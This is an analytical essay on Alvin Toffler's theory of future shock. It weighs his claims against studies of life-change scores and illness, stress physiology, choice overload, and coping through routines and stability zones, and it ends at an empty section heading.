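# Alvin Toffler on society's capacity to adapt to rapid change

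## What Toffler meant by future shock

Alvin Toffler (1928–2016), an American journalist who worked for a time at *Fortune* magazine, was one of the best-known futurists of the twentieth century. He set out the idea of "future shock" in a 1965 article for *Horizon*, "The Future as a Way of Life", then spent five years interviewing scientists, officials, psychiatrists and hippies for his book *Future Shock* (1970). His wife, Heidi Toffler, supplied much of the research, thinking and editing, according to her Los Angeles Times obituary, *She saw the world to come* (2019). He later said that the book was as much hers as his, iNFOnews reported. The critic Ted Gioia writes in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* (2023) that it sold at least six million copies. Toffler wrote that he had coined the phrase, but Gioia traces it to a 1963 talk by Charles Weingartner and Neil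 Postman, who used it for a social paralysis caused by rapid technological change.

In the *Horizon* article, Toffler used "future shock" to mean the stress and disorientation caused by too much change in too short a time. In the book he defined it more exactly, as "the distress, both physical and psychological, that arises from an overload" of the body's adaptive systems and of a person's decision-making. He argued that a human being can absorb only so much change, that the limits are "discoverable", and that the rich countries were speeding up change without first finding out what those limits were. He called future shock "a real sickness", though he conceded that no medical index listed it.

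Toffler modelled future shock on culture shock, the confusion of a traveller who has lost the familiar cues about what is polite, what is late and what is a joke. A traveller can go home, but victims of future shock are already at home and cannot get their familiar culture back because it has disappeared. In a 1965 passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Why all of us need to be futurists* (2016), Toffler asked readers to imagine a whole society, including its "most traditional members", moved into a new world. By 1970 he had changed the phrase to "most irrational members", which fits the way the book treats people who resist change.

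Toffler's claim is about the speed of change in modern life, whereas many other writers have complained about its direction. He held that the rate of change has effects of its own, whether the changes are good or bad, so a promotion and an eviction would draw on the same limited capacity to adapt. Evidence for the theory therefore has to separate the effects of speed from the other things that make change painful.

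Toffler presented future shock as an extension of cultural lag, a concept that the American sociologist William Ogburn introduced in 1922. Ogburn argued that strain arises when one part of a society changes faster than another, as when machines change faster than the customs and laws that deal with them. Toffler added a second gap, between the pace of change in people's surroundings and the limited pace at which people can respond. Updating laws and customs to match the machines would ease the strain Ogburn described but might worsen the strain Toffler described, because people would then have to adapt to the new laws and customs as well.

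The island of Manus, north of New Guinea, is a difficult case for Toffler because it changed very fast with little apparent damage. The anthropologist Margaret Mead reported that its people went from a stone-age life to a twentieth-century one within a generation, and she argued that people find it easier to exchange one whole way of life for another than to take on fragments. Toffler replied that nobody escapes the limit, but he cited no harm on Manus to show it. He also replied that the islanders had imported a finished culture, whereas the industrial countries must invent theirs out of parts that do not fit together. That is a fair point, but it is Ogburn's. Only the last reply belongs to Toffler's own theory. He said that the industrial countries face an endless run of temporary cultures, a claim that Manus cannot test because it went through a single change.

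### From faster change to failing judgment

Toffler argued that change is accelerating, which makes daily life more transient, novel and diverse. In his view, this combination exposes people to more stimulation than they can handle, and their judgment and health deteriorate.

Toffler called the speeding up of change the "accelerative thrust" and explained it as a loop in which people put an idea to practical use, the use spreads, and its spread prompts new ideas. Since each new machine can combine with the existing ones, the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of machines. He cited a study of electrical appliances in the United States by Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute. A group of appliances introduced before 1920 took an average of thirty-four years to reach peak production, while a group introduced between 1939 and 1959 took an average of eight.

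Transience is the rate at which a person's ties to things, places, people, organisations and ideas turn over. When these ties get shorter, a person encounters more situations in a given year. Novelty is the share of those situations for which past experience is no guide. Diversity is the range of options available. Toffler reported that the number of soaps and detergents on the American grocery shelf rose from 65 to 200 between 1950 and 1963. He used the term "overchoice" for having so many options that the effort of choosing cancels the benefit of variety.

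Transience, novelty and diversity do their damage in combination. Transience means people must decide more quickly. Novelty makes their decisions harder because they can no longer rely on habit. A commuter can board the 8:05 without thinking, but cannot settle a job offer that way. Diversity adds to the information each decision needs. People must therefore decide faster just when deciding well takes longer. This argument is the best-reasoned part of the book, and a reader can accept it while doubting that future shock is a disease.

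Toffler drew on the psychologist D. E. Berlyne, who held that the nervous system works best at a certain rate of stimulation and performs badly both above and below it. Toffler called the range in which people function well the adaptive range. Future shock occurs when stimulation exceeds that range. Too little change also harms people, so he did not recommend a quiet life for everyone. He reasoned that a society can be no more rational than its members, so he expected mass overload to show in public life. He thought it already had, in drug use, mysticism, vandalism and apathy. For the harm to health, he relied on laboratory work and studies of life events and illness.

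Toffler never said where the top of the band lies. He wrote that nobody knows how fast people can revise their mental picture of the world, and that the limits might "stretch so far beyond present needs" that the worry would be groundless. This is a large concession, because his theory depends on ordinary life in 1970 having been close to the upper limit, and not only on the existence of a limit, which almost anyone would accept.

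### Whether change had accelerated

Toffler admitted that no absolute measure of change exists. A rate is the number of events in an interval, and somebody has to decide what counts as an event. He instead offered statistics covering long periods. The number of cities with a million or more inhabitants rose from four in 1850 to 141 in 1960. Roughly half of all the energy people had used in two thousand years had been used in the last hundred. Output in the advanced economies was doubling about every fifteen years.

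An essay on the website Resilience points out that Toffler changes the time frame of his evidence. His figures for cities and energy go back to 1850, while those for economic growth, on which much of his argument depends, come from the post-war boom. He projected that growth over a seventy-year life, with perhaps five doublings, so that a person would grow old in a society producing thirty-two times as much as in the year of their birth. Growth in the rich countries slowed after the early 1970s.

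A more damaging objection came within a year of publication, in a short note also called *Future Shock* (1971) and signed JMC, almost certainly the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy. *Future Shock* (1971) distinguishes how fast technology advances from how fast it changes people's lives. Between 1890 and 1930, electric light, central heating, the telephone, the car, films and radio came into common use. They moved the middle class to the suburbs, ended its reliance on servants and changed courtship. Technology changed daily life less in the thirty years before 1971. Television mostly strengthened what radio had begun, and generating electricity from uranium instead of coal made no difference to the people using it. The note attributes much of the stress of the late 1960s to social and political change rather than to technology, which people had wrongly blamed. It also forecasts that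 rapid technological change in daily life will resume within five or ten years.

Seen this way, Young's appliance figures lose some of their force. His earlier group included the refrigerator and the vacuum cleaner, and his later one the electric frying pan. A frying pan can spread through a country in eight years partly because it asks so little of anyone. (Television, which asked more, was in the later group as well.)

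Toffler can answer part of this, because his theory concerns change as people experience it, which includes social change. Gioia complains that he said little about social upheaval, but that is truer of the 1965 article than of the book, which has chapters on marriage, subcultures and the workplace. So future shock could still be a correct diagnosis of the 1960s even if the 1971 note is right about technology. But Toffler would lose his argument that technological change feeds on itself, and with it his grounds for expecting each decade to be harder than the last.

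### Soldiers, tornado survivors and travellers

Toffler acknowledged that he had less direct data on what happens to people above the adaptive range than on what happens below it. In his introduction he explained that he had relied on anecdote and the opinions of well-informed people where hard data were lacking, and that he offered "no apology for it". To describe people above the range, he generalised from three groups.

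Toffler's first example was soldiers. In Burma during the Second World War, a man fighting behind Japanese lines with the Chindits, a British-led guerrilla force, fell asleep while machine-gun bullets struck the ground around him. Such apathy was common enough there that army doctors named it Long Range Penetration Strain. After the Normandy landings, researchers led by R. L. Swank studied 5,000 American and English combat casualties. They described fatigue, then confusion and irritability, with men throwing themselves to the ground at the slightest sound, and finally a listlessness in which they stopped trying to save themselves.

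Tornado survivors behaved just as strangely. In Waco, Texas, in 1953, a girl climbed through the broken display window of a music store, calmly bought a record and walked out while objects flew around inside. A woman in Udall, Kansas, recalled jumping out of a window with her husband and running without knowing where they were going. Toffler's third group was travellers in culture shock, whom the psychologist Sven Lundstedt described as anxious, confused and often apathetic. In all three groups Toffler found confusion or a distorted sense of reality, then fatigue, anxiety and irritability, and then a point of no return at which people withdraw into apathy.

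The resemblance is real, but it does not show that speed was the cause. The soldier faces lost sleep, the deaths of friends and the threat of death as well as rapid change. For the tornado survivor, the change is over in minutes, but the grief and the ruined house remain. Toffler saw that danger was a complication. The traveller is therefore his most useful case, because a foreign city may be safe. But he also allowed that the foreign society may be changing very slowly, in which case the traveller's trouble is unfamiliarity. Lundstedt's description also includes feelings of loss, isolation and loneliness, whereas a person who lives through twenty years of change at home at least has neighbours going through it too.

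Isolating the effect of speed would require comparing people who went through the same changes and losses at different speeds. None of the three cases provides that comparison. They also don't show how often people break down, because Swank's team studied men who were already casualties and left out those who coped under the same fire. Half a century later, Wilson (2019), in *Back to the 'Future Shock'*, still cited survivors of war, earthquakes and floods as people who show the results of overstimulation, and the same difficulty applies.

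### Four ways of failing to cope

Toffler thought that many people under the pressure of change fall back on one of four strategies, though most do not collapse like Swank's soldiers. The denier refuses to take in new information and insists that young people were always rebellious and that nothing has really changed. The specialist keeps up in one narrow field and shuts out the rest, like a doctor who adopts every medical advance but rejects social ones. The reversionist clings to routines that used to work. Toffler included in this group supporters of the conservative politicians Barry Goldwater and George Wallace, and young radicals who dreamed of rural communes. The super-simplifier uses a single idea to explain everything, or turns to a single act, such as violence or drug-taking, that pushes all other problems aside.

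This covers nearly everyone. People who reject new ideas are deniers or reversionists, people who seize on them are super-simplifiers, and people who master the new ideas of one profession are specialists. Riots and total apathy are both symptoms. The 1971 note's doubt that technology had lately changed daily life very much would presumably count as denial, which would turn an objection to the theory into evidence for it.

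Testing the typology would require measuring people's exposure to change separately from their response to it. It would count against Toffler if people with a high turnover of jobs, homes and friends were no more given to denial, nostalgia or single-cause explanations than people with settled lives. It would also count against him if these habits were equally common in slower centuries, and nostalgic politicians and sects with one answer to everything did exist before the 1960s. Toffler accepted that these strategies have healthy versions and that some may be necessary under overload. He thought that they do harm when a person lacks a clear grasp of reality and firm priorities. But an observer then has to decide who has a clear grasp of reality, and the people Toffler criticized came from much of the American political spectrum.

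### Whether people adapted

GBH's *Future Shock Author Alvin Toffler Dies at 87* (2016) quotes a 2010 report in which the radio reporter Martin Kaste observed that accelerating change did not seem to be driving people crazy. Hines (2014), who teaches foresight at the University of Houston and admires the book, agrees in *Future Shock revisited*. He thinks that people proved more resilient than the book forecast and that values have changed fairly gradually. His explanation, that systems seek equilibrium, comes closer to restating this than explaining it. He also sees gains in several of the changes Toffler counted as losses, since renting instead of owning is now called sharing and a series of different careers may make life more interesting. In *Maybe the future isn't so shocking after all*, written about fifty years after the book, Kevin Allison points out that the world did not fall apart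 after 1970.

Toffler replied to Kaste that younger generations may simply have become more adapted to change. This weakens his original theory, because if children who grow up amid rapid change can cope with it, the limit depends at least partly on upbringing and is not a fixed property of the organism. The book already contained elements of this milder theory. It argued that children learn how long things are supposed to last, and that people who expect situations to be brief are less often jolted when they end. In this version, future shock mainly affects people who grew up when change was slower, and it should become less common as those generations die, unless the pace keeps rising.

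Some writers think it did keep rising and the forecast came true late. Colvin (2017), in *The Shockingly Prescient 1970 Social Theory That Explains the World Right Now*, called future shock arguably the predominant force in society. Allison also presents the case for this view, citing the flood of information from the internet and smartphones. But distress that rises alongside speed may have other causes, as it may on a battlefield.

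Gioia takes the opposite view, that there is little shock to explain. Film studios keep reviving old characters, and in 2023 Harrison Ford, aged 80, was at Cannes to promote a role he had first played four decades earlier. Many of the biggest names in rock are those of the 1970s. Social media feeds show almost the same things from one day to the next, and the people who scroll through them are numb. A reader commenting on Gioia's essay replies that numbness is what being in shock looks like. Toffler's text supports the reader, since apathy is the last stage in all three of his cases. But if frenzy and apathy both count as evidence for the theory, it has the same problem as the four types.

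The book contains a better reply in Toffler's observation that people under a heavy load choose light, predictable entertainment, such as detective stories, to keep their total stimulation down. People might likewise want familiar films and songs when their work and tools keep changing. If so, the taste for the familiar should be strongest among those whose lives change most. Gioia's examples come from the market as a whole, so they cannot show whether this is true.

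## What studies show about change, overload and health

Toffler's main evidence that change makes people ill came from Thomas Holmes, a physician at the University of Washington, and Richard Rahe, a young psychiatrist who worked with him. In the 1960s they devised a numerical measure of how much a person's life had changed in a given period. Toffler needed this because without such a measure nobody could check a claim about the rate of change.

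### The Holmes-Rahe scale

Holmes and Rahe listed some forty events that force people to alter their routines, from a bereavement to a holiday. They asked 394 people to compare each event with marriage, which they set at an arbitrary 500. In *Demographic and Psychosocial Characteristics of Men in the United States Navy*, Rahe (1978) explained that raters decided whether an event such as moving house took more or less readjustment than marriage, then chose a number in proportion. Holmes and Rahe averaged the answers and divided them by ten to get each event's "life-change units". The list that the textbook publisher Macmillan prints gives 100 for the death of a spouse, 73 for divorce, 50 for marriage, 20 for a change of residence, 13 for a vacation and 12 for Christmas. A person's score for a year is the sum of the units for every event in it, welcome or not.

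These weights make five house moves in a year equal to the death of a husband or wife, which hardly anyone would believe. The raters compared single events with marriage, and nobody asked them whether several small changes add up to a large one. Holmes and Rahe assumed that they do, and Toffler's idea of a single limited capacity for change depends heavily on that assumption.

The weights also vary with the people who set them. Chaudhury, Srivastava and colleagues (2006), in *A Life Events Scale for Armed Forces personnel*, asked 200 Indian servicemen to rate events from 0 to 100. The servicemen gave 69 to losing an identity card, the same as fighting in a war and more than the death of a close relative (58). Two of their ratings, however, fit Toffler's argument about speed. An ordinary posting scored 23, and a posting within 48 hours scored 62. The change is much the same but the time is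 shorter, a comparison that Toffler's soldiers and tornado survivors could not provide. But the ratings measure how much readjustment the men expect, not whether they fall ill. The servicemen also classed the ordinary posting as desirable and the hurried one as undesirable, so dislike may account for some of the gap.

### Three cruisers at sea

In August 1967, Rahe and Commander Ransom Arthur, who headed a Navy psychiatric research unit in San Diego, gave the crews of three cruisers questionnaires about the past year. About six months later, they checked the ships' medical records. Toffler reported that among some 3,000 men, the 10 percent with the most life change had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10 percent with the least. He thought this "nailed down" the link between change and illness.

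The Navy Medical Neuropsychiatric Research Unit's *Abstracts of Completed Research* (1968) reports a smaller difference than Toffler does. Among 2,684 men, the 30 per cent with the most life change reported almost one-third more illnesses than the 30 per cent with the least. The two figures do not conflict, because Toffler's compares narrower extremes. Rahe, Jack Mahan and Arthur published their results in the *Journal of Psychosomatic Research* in 1970, with a correlation of 0.118 between life change and illness. Squaring the correlation shows that life change was associated with about 1.4 per cent of the variation in illness. The link is probably real, but a ship's doctor could predict very little about a sailor's health from his score.

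A third of the men never visited the dispensary, and most of the illnesses were minor. Illness peaked when the ships' operations involved heavy work and some fear for safety. The best predictors of a man's future illness were his existing symptoms and his recent health. The difference between high-change and low-change men held for injuries as well as infections. This is a problem for the idea that change wears down the body's defences, because weaker resistance to viruses would not explain a sprained ankle. A greater readiness to report to the dispensary would explain both injuries and infections.

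The scale did worse in a study of 687 enlisted men on an attack carrier off Vietnam. Over a six-month deployment, the civilian weights did not distinguish the men who would fall ill from the rest. The researchers had to derive new weights from the crew's own illnesses after they had occurred, and these weights may not suit another crew.

### Whether change does the harm

By the late 1970s researchers had many criticisms of the scale. Johnson and Sarason (1978), in *Recent Developments in Research on Life Stress*, found that studies usually reported correlations of 0.2 to 0.3 between life change and the outcomes they measured, so life change accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in those outcomes. Even this figure may overstate the effect of life change, because people who have just had a heart attack may search their memories for a cause, and depressed people may recall more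 bad events or bring more of them about. Following healthy people over time, as the cruiser study did, removes some of this bias, but a third factor could still cause both the life changes and the illness.

Many of the events also look like symptoms of illness. Hudgens thought that as many as 29 of the 42 on the early list could be signs or consequences of it, including changes in sleeping and eating habits and trouble with the boss. This overlap doesn't fully explain the link between events and health. As Johnson and Sarason note, Mueller, Edwards and Yarvis still found a link when they counted only events outside a person's control.

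The most damaging criticism of Toffler concerns his claim that good and bad events, such as a promotion and an eviction, strain a person in the same way. Vinokur and Selzer scored the two kinds separately and found that only the bad events were associated with depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. According to *Acceleration of Anxiety, Depression, and Suicide*, later researchers have tended to concentrate on negative events. Some evidence does support Toffler. Wallace, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *The social readjustment rating scale*, describe work by Scully and colleagues in which the full list of events explained more of the variation in stress symptoms than the undesirable events alone. But a longer list usually explains more than a shorter one, so this result does not show that the pleasant events did any harm.

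The same event can also mean different things to different people. Johnson and Sarason give the example of pregnancy, which may be a disaster for an unmarried girl of sixteen and a joy for a woman who has been married for ten years without children, though the scale gives both 40 points. The psychologist Suzanne Kobasa studied executives with high life-change scores. Those who stayed well had a stronger sense of commitment, meaning and control than those who fell ill, according to a summary in *Resilience in Cancer Patients*.

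Rahe himself, writing with Arthur in *Life Change and Illness Studies* (1978), admitted that early work in the field had led to simplistic explanations. In the early Seattle studies, about 30 per cent of the people with very high life-change scores did not become ill in the following year. Rahe and Arthur proposed a chain of steps between an event and an illness. A person perceives the event, may defend against it psychologically, reacts physically, and copes with that reaction well or badly. If symptoms follow, the person may see a doctor, who may record an illness. High life change could lead to more recorded illness through any of these steps, and the last two affect only whether an illness is reported.

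Toffler thought that a major change does its damage by forcing many small ones. Simply Psychology's *Social Readjustment Rating Scale (SRRS)* reports that daily hassles tended to predict anxiety and depression better than the scale did, which gives his view some support. But hassles such as a long commute or a shortage of money often wear people down because they do not change.

Researchers have revised the scale several times, but most users have ignored the revisions. Wallace and colleagues collected new ratings from 540 adults, mainly in Britain, and replaced items such as "Wife begin or stop work" and a mortgage "over $10,000". The new weights were higher than those of 1967 but broadly in the same order. Every event is rated relative to marriage, which may disrupt people less now that so many couples live together first. That alone would raise the other scores, so the higher weights do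 not show that life has become harder to adjust to.

### The widowers

Toffler suggested that change might even kill. He opened with the case of the novelist Somerset Maugham's father, who died after losing his wife and building a new house. Three Navy researchers, Rahe, McKean and Arthur, had used the same case. *A longitudinal study of life-change and illness patterns*, by the same researchers, drew its data from the health records of 50 Navy and Marine personnel discharged for psychiatric illness, so the data concern disability, not death.

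The study of 4,486 British widowers aged 55 or older is much better evidence. Michael Young, Bernard Benjamin and Chris Wallis published it in *The Lancet* in 1963, and Colin Murray Parkes and others followed the same men for longer in a 1969 paper, "Broken Heart". In the first six months after their wives' deaths, 213 of the men died, roughly sixty more (about 40 per cent) than would be expected among married men of the same age. The death rate then fell gradually to that of married men.

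Most people would attribute this to grief, but Toffler thought the cause might be the number of major changes a widower has to make in a short time. He may have been partly right, since a man who has lost his wife may also have to learn to cook, manage on less money and rebuild his social life. But grief and upheaval begin and ease together, so researchers cannot separate their effects using these death rates. They would have to compare widowers whose daily lives changed a great deal with those whose lives changed little, or find people who faced the upheaval without the loss. Rahe and Arthur mention one such group, old people entering nursing homes, whose death rates are unexpectedly high in the first year. But people often enter a nursing home because their health is already failing.

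### From personal events to social change

Even if all these objections failed and life change did make people ill, a faster-changing society would not necessarily have sicker people. The cruiser study compared men on the same ships in the same year, all living in the same accelerating society. It can therefore show that a sailor with an eventful year is at more risk than his shipmate, but not what happens when the pace of change rises for everyone.

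Toffler's argument also assumes that social acceleration raises people's life-change scores. This is plausible for jobs and house moves. But the events with the most points are deaths and broken marriages, and people in slow-changing societies lost husbands, wives and children far more often than Americans did in 1970. The scale gives 100 points for the death of a spouse and 63 for the death of a close relative, so a farming family in 1850 might well have scored higher than a suburban family that moved every few years. Toffler never estimated the average score for an earlier period.

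Another reason for doubt is that Chaudhury and colleagues found almost the same average total for the past year among Indian soldiers in field areas, which included zones of counter-insurgency (119 units), as among those in peacetime stations (118). American life expectancy also rose from about 47 years in 1900 to about 71 in 1970, despite any harm from accelerating change. Better medicine and sanitation could have hidden some of that harm, so the rise does not refute Toffler, but it limits how large the harm can have been.

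### Novelty and the stress response

Toffler tried to use physiology to explain how life events could lead to illness. When something unexpected happens, the pupils widen, the muscles tense, and breathing and heart rate change. Psychologists call this the orientation response. The Soviet scientist E. N. Sokolov proposed that brain cells store a model of familiar stimuli and compare each new stimulus with it. In his account, the response occurs unless the two match, in which case the cortex inhibits the brain's arousal system. Toffler wrote that the response occurs thousands of times a day and that these responses wear the body down "bit by minute bit" until they damage tissue.

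Sokolov's account of the orientation response counts against Toffler's argument, because the response fades once a stimulus has occurred a few times and become part of the brain's model of its surroundings. This process is called habituation. For example, a person who moves beside a railway line stops noticing the trains. Toffler could answer that a fast-changing society keeps supplying new stimuli before people get used to the old ones, but he offered no count showing that people in such a society have more orientation responses than, say, a hunter in a forest. He also cited no measurements of tissue damage from the responses. Ardie Lubin, a sleep researcher he quoted, called continual responses "probably very stressful" and likened people overloaded with novelty to anxiety neurotics, but gave no measurements.

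Toffler described a second, hormonal response to demands that last longer, which he called the adaptive reaction. The pituitary gland releases the hormone ACTH, which makes the adrenal glands produce corticosteroids, and these raise blood pressure and release stored energy. Toffler cited experiments by Lennart Levi, who ran a stress laboratory in Stockholm, to show how easily emotion stimulates the adrenal glands. Levi showed male medical students film clips of murder, torture and executions. The adrenalin in their urine rose by an average of 70 per cent and the noradrenalin by 35 per cent. He then showed young female office workers a different film on each of four nights. Their output of these hormones fell during a bland travelogue and rose during the war film *Paths of Glory*, a thriller and the comedy *Charley's Aunt*.

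The comedy is Toffler's best evidence, because it suggests that pleasant excitement stirs the body much as fear does. The travelogue is a problem for his argument, because it presumably showed the women places they had never seen, yet it calmed them. Emotion, rather than novelty alone, seems to have raised their hormone levels. A rise during a film is also a sign of arousal rather than harm.

Toffler concluded that the adrenal response hardly depends on the kind of emotion, but other measurements suggest that the body distinguishes between kinds of demand. The Navy Medical Neuropsychiatric Research Unit took blood from 32 men in underwater demolition training. Their uric acid rose when they took on hard tasks eagerly, and their cholesterol rose when they felt overburdened. The body's response also depends on how people interpret events. Rahe and Arthur report that, among parents whose children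 were dying of leukaemia, those who could hold off their distress showed no rise in a stress hormone, while those who could not showed a marked rise. The same review describes an exception to Toffler's claim that stressed human populations have fewer children. After a coal tip slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan in 1966, killing 116 children and 28 adults, the birth rate rose by nearly half over the next few years, and not only in bereaved families.

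Research better supports Toffler's warning about prolonged stress. Researchers now call the wear that builds up when the stress response is activated too often or doesn't stop "allostatic load." But prolonged stress is not the same as rapid change. In 1998 Sheldon Cohen and colleagues gave cold viruses to 276 healthy volunteers. Those with severe difficulties that had lasted a month or more, mainly unemployment and conflict with family or friends, were more likely to develop a cold, but those who had been through severe, brief events were not. In a 2019 review, Cohen, Michael Murphy and Aric Prather emphasized that most people who experience stressful events do not get sick.

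### Too much information

Toffler divided the mental side of overload into sensory, cognitive and decisional levels. His evidence for sensory overload was little more than the glazed faces of dancers at rock concerts, who had chosen to be there. For cognitive overload he drew on experiments in which psychologists treated a person as a channel with a limited capacity and measured how much information could pass through it. It is well established that people have such limits. Toffler illustrated the idea with a factory worker who has to press a button whenever a red block goes by on a conveyor belt. If the belt speeds up, or the worker has to look for a pattern of colours, mistakes increase.

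Toffler then connected overload with mental illness. He relied on the psychologist James G. Miller, who described word-association tests in which healthy people under time pressure gave answers more like those of people with schizophrenia. Unlike Toffler, Miller speculated that the illness causes the overload, by reducing a person's capacity so that patients make errors at ordinary speeds that other people make only at high speeds. The tests did not show that time pressure made people ill.

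Who sets the pace also matters. In research on sleep loss, Lubin and Harold Williams found that tired people working at their own speed slowed down but could remain accurate, whereas those who had to keep up with a task missed things. Much of life resembles the first case, since a reader can put down a newspaper. Toffler asserted, without measuring it, that society increasingly sets the pace of people's decisions, which would make ordinary life more like the second. At least in workplaces, research supports a milder version of his view. In a 2004 review, Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis described a common finding that decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse, much as the idea of an adaptive range would predict.

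### Too many options

Toffler's claim about decisions was that more options mean slower choices, and he said that laboratory tests proved it. They do, but the effect is smaller than he implied. The British psychologist William Hick found in 1952 that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of options, roughly

reaction time = *a* + *b* × log₂(*n*)

where *n* is the number of equally likely options, *a* is a fixed delay and *b* is the extra time for each bit of information. A bit is what a person needs to decide between two equally likely alternatives, and each doubling of the options adds one. Two options take one bit and eight take three, so going from two to eight adds two bits. Going from two to a hundred and twenty-eight adds only six.

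Under Hick's law, the rise from 65 to 200 soaps and detergents on Toffler's grocery shelf adds about 1.6 bits of information to the shopper's choice. At 0.15 seconds per bit, a typical laboratory figure, that would add a quarter of a second to the decision. The estimate is absurd for real shopping because Hick's subjects responded to signals they already knew and did not have to compare products. The reaction-time experiments therefore cannot support Toffler's claim about overchoice, which needed studies of people choosing between things they might want.

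In 2000 Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported that 3 per cent of shoppers who stopped at a display of 24 jams bought one, compared with 30 per cent of those who stopped at a display of six. The result became famous but did not hold up as a general rule. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between experiments. In 2015 Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman examined what might explain those differences and found that large selections cause trouble when the options are complex, the task is difficult (for instance, because time is short), or people do not know what they want.

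These conditions are close to the combination of diversity, novelty and haste that Toffler described, so the later research gives some support to that part of his theory. It gives very little support to his habit of counting products on a shelf. The harm it finds is also much milder than the breakdown he predicted. People with too many options tend to put off the choice or regret it afterwards.

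## Coping strategies for individuals and schools

Toffler thought people already defend themselves against overload without noticing. They pull down the blinds, take the familiar route home or leave a decision to someone else. He once watched a sociologist, just back from a crowded conference, refuse to choose from a restaurant menu and tell her husband to choose for her. He advised people to use such tactics deliberately, watching for insomnia, irritability and unexplained tiredness, and then speeding up or slowing down the parts of their lives they control.

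### Stability zones

A stability zone is a relationship, habit or place that a person keeps constant while other parts of life change. Toffler noticed them in people who seemed to thrive on upheaval. One man had gone through several love affairs, a divorce and a remarriage in a short time, and was always looking for new foods, books and ideas. But he had kept the same job for ten years, drove a battered seven-year-old car, and still had his old friends from work and college. A professor who had moved seven times in ten years kept the same timetable wherever he was. He read from eight to nine in the morning, exercised for forty-five minutes at lunchtime, and took a half-hour nap before working until ten at night.

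Toffler also suggested that people space out major changes. He advised against taking a job transfer too soon after a divorce or moving house too soon after the birth of a child, and said a new widow should not rush to sell her house.

A school reorganisation in an American suburb came close to testing Toffler's rule. The district converted a middle school into a junior high, so 38 pupils had to change schools two years running. In *School Transitions and Adjustment During Early Adolescence*, Crockett, Petersen and colleagues (1989) compared them with 181 pupils who moved once, at the later age. Those who moved twice did worse, mainly in their grades, so the first move did not seem to prepare them for the second. The 34 pupils who made only the early move also did worse than the late movers, so age may explain part of the harm. In Milwaukee, Roberta Simmons and colleagues (1987) counted changes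 such as a new school, puberty, a house move and a family break-up. Children who went through several at about the same time tended to have lower grades, and girls also tended to have lower self-esteem. This is closer to Toffler's rule, although a family break-up does harm for reasons other than timing.

The evidence for stability zones is weaker. Almost everyone has kept something for ten years, so anyone who looks closely at a restless person will nearly always find a stability zone. Toffler needed to show that people who broke down under the same amount of change had fewer of them. Nobody appears to have made that comparison or tested stability zones in a trial.

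Simmons proposed a very similar idea, the "arena of comfort", a part of life where a young person can recover from strain elsewhere. Mortimer and Call, in *Arenas of Comfort in Adolescence*, used data from 1,000 adolescents and concluded that more supportive surroundings would improve their mental health. But support may help people whether or not the rest of their lives is changing, while Toffler's idea requires that security in one area of life soften the effect of trouble in another. Beam, Gil-Rivas and colleagues (2002), in *Adolescent Problem Behavior and Depressed Mood Risk and Protection*, found several such effects on problem behaviour among 11th-graders but none on depressive symptoms. Among 1,036 students at three Boston-area high schools, there was little sign that family support protected their mood against trouble with friends, or that support from friends protected it against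 trouble in the family.

Research on daily routines gives the professor's timetable some support. *Exploring Perceived Changes to Mental Health* (Fisher, Dear and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 70 healthy Australian adults. About half of them spent two weeks cutting back on regular sleep and exercise, enjoyable activities, plans and contact with friends. This group's average depression score rose from 1.5 to as high as 7.0 on a 27-point scale, then fell again when they resumed their usual habits. The control group's score stayed at about 2. However, the participants knew the purpose of the trial, and those who cut back gave up pleasant and healthy things as well as regular ones. The trial therefore doesn't separate the effect of losing routine from the effect of losing, for example, the company of friends, which people can have without meeting at a regular time and place.

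Outside the laboratory, the link between disrupted routines and psychiatric symptoms looks weak. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Daily routine disruptions and psychiatric symptoms amid COVID-19*, combined 53 studies with 910,503 respondents and found a correlation of 0.11, about the same as Rahe found between life change and illness on the cruisers. Nearly all the studies measured routines and symptoms at the same time, and depressed people often let their routines slip, so the symptoms may have caused some of the disruption.

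A fixed routine may matter more to people with bipolar disorder, whose episodes may follow disturbances of the body clock. A two-year trial with 175 acutely ill patients compared intensive clinical management with a therapy that makes daily routines more regular and addresses relationship problems. According to *Psychosocial treatment and interventions for bipolar disorder*, patients given the therapy recovered no faster, but those who had it during the acute phase stayed well longer afterwards. All four randomised trials in *Social Rhythm Therapies for Mood Disorders* involved bipolar patients, so they are a poor guide to what healthy people gain from routines such as a regular nap.

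### The Time and Emotion Forecast

To avoid too many changes at once, people have to anticipate them. Toffler proposed an exercise called a Time and Emotion Forecast. A person lists the main areas of life, such as health, work, leisure, marriage, children and parents, and estimates the percentage of time and of emotional energy that each one takes. Neither set of percentages may total more than 100. A nine-to-five job with a half-hour commute takes about 25 per cent of a man's time when nights, weekends and holidays are included in the total. It may take much less of his emotional energy if he is bored and secure in the job. The person then fills in the same list for next year and for five or ten years ahead.

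Toffler's example is a forty-year-old middle manager with two teenage sons, two surviving parents or in-laws and the beginnings of an ulcer. Within five years the sons will probably have left home, so the share for children will fall. The share for parents will probably rise as they age, and steeply if they become ill. If they are likely to die in that time, he has to face that too. His own health will not improve, and he can guess at the chances of a promotion, reorganisation or transfer. By comparing the years, he can see which will bring the largest shifts. If his sons are due to leave just as a parent needs care, he may decide not to move house or change profession that year.

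The forecast is useful for making a person think about predictable changes, but it is a poor measure of how much change lies ahead. If the manager moves to another company, work still takes 25 per cent of his time, although his office, boss and colleagues are new. The forecast therefore misses much of what Toffler meant by transience. It also cannot predict a sudden death or dismissal.

People also tend to be poor at predicting how a change will make them feel. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after a decision on tenure, a permanent university post. They expected unhappiness after a refusal to last longer than it seemed to have lasted for people who had been refused. A manager with the same tendency might postpone a move he could have coped with quite well.

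Toffler did not think personal tactics would be enough, because staying put gets harder as everything else changes. A family may keep its house while the neighbourhood changes around it. A driver can keep an old car until the repair bills get too high, and an employee who refuses a transfer may lose the job. Even the man with the ten-year job had a stability zone only as long as his employer kept him on.

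### Help from other people

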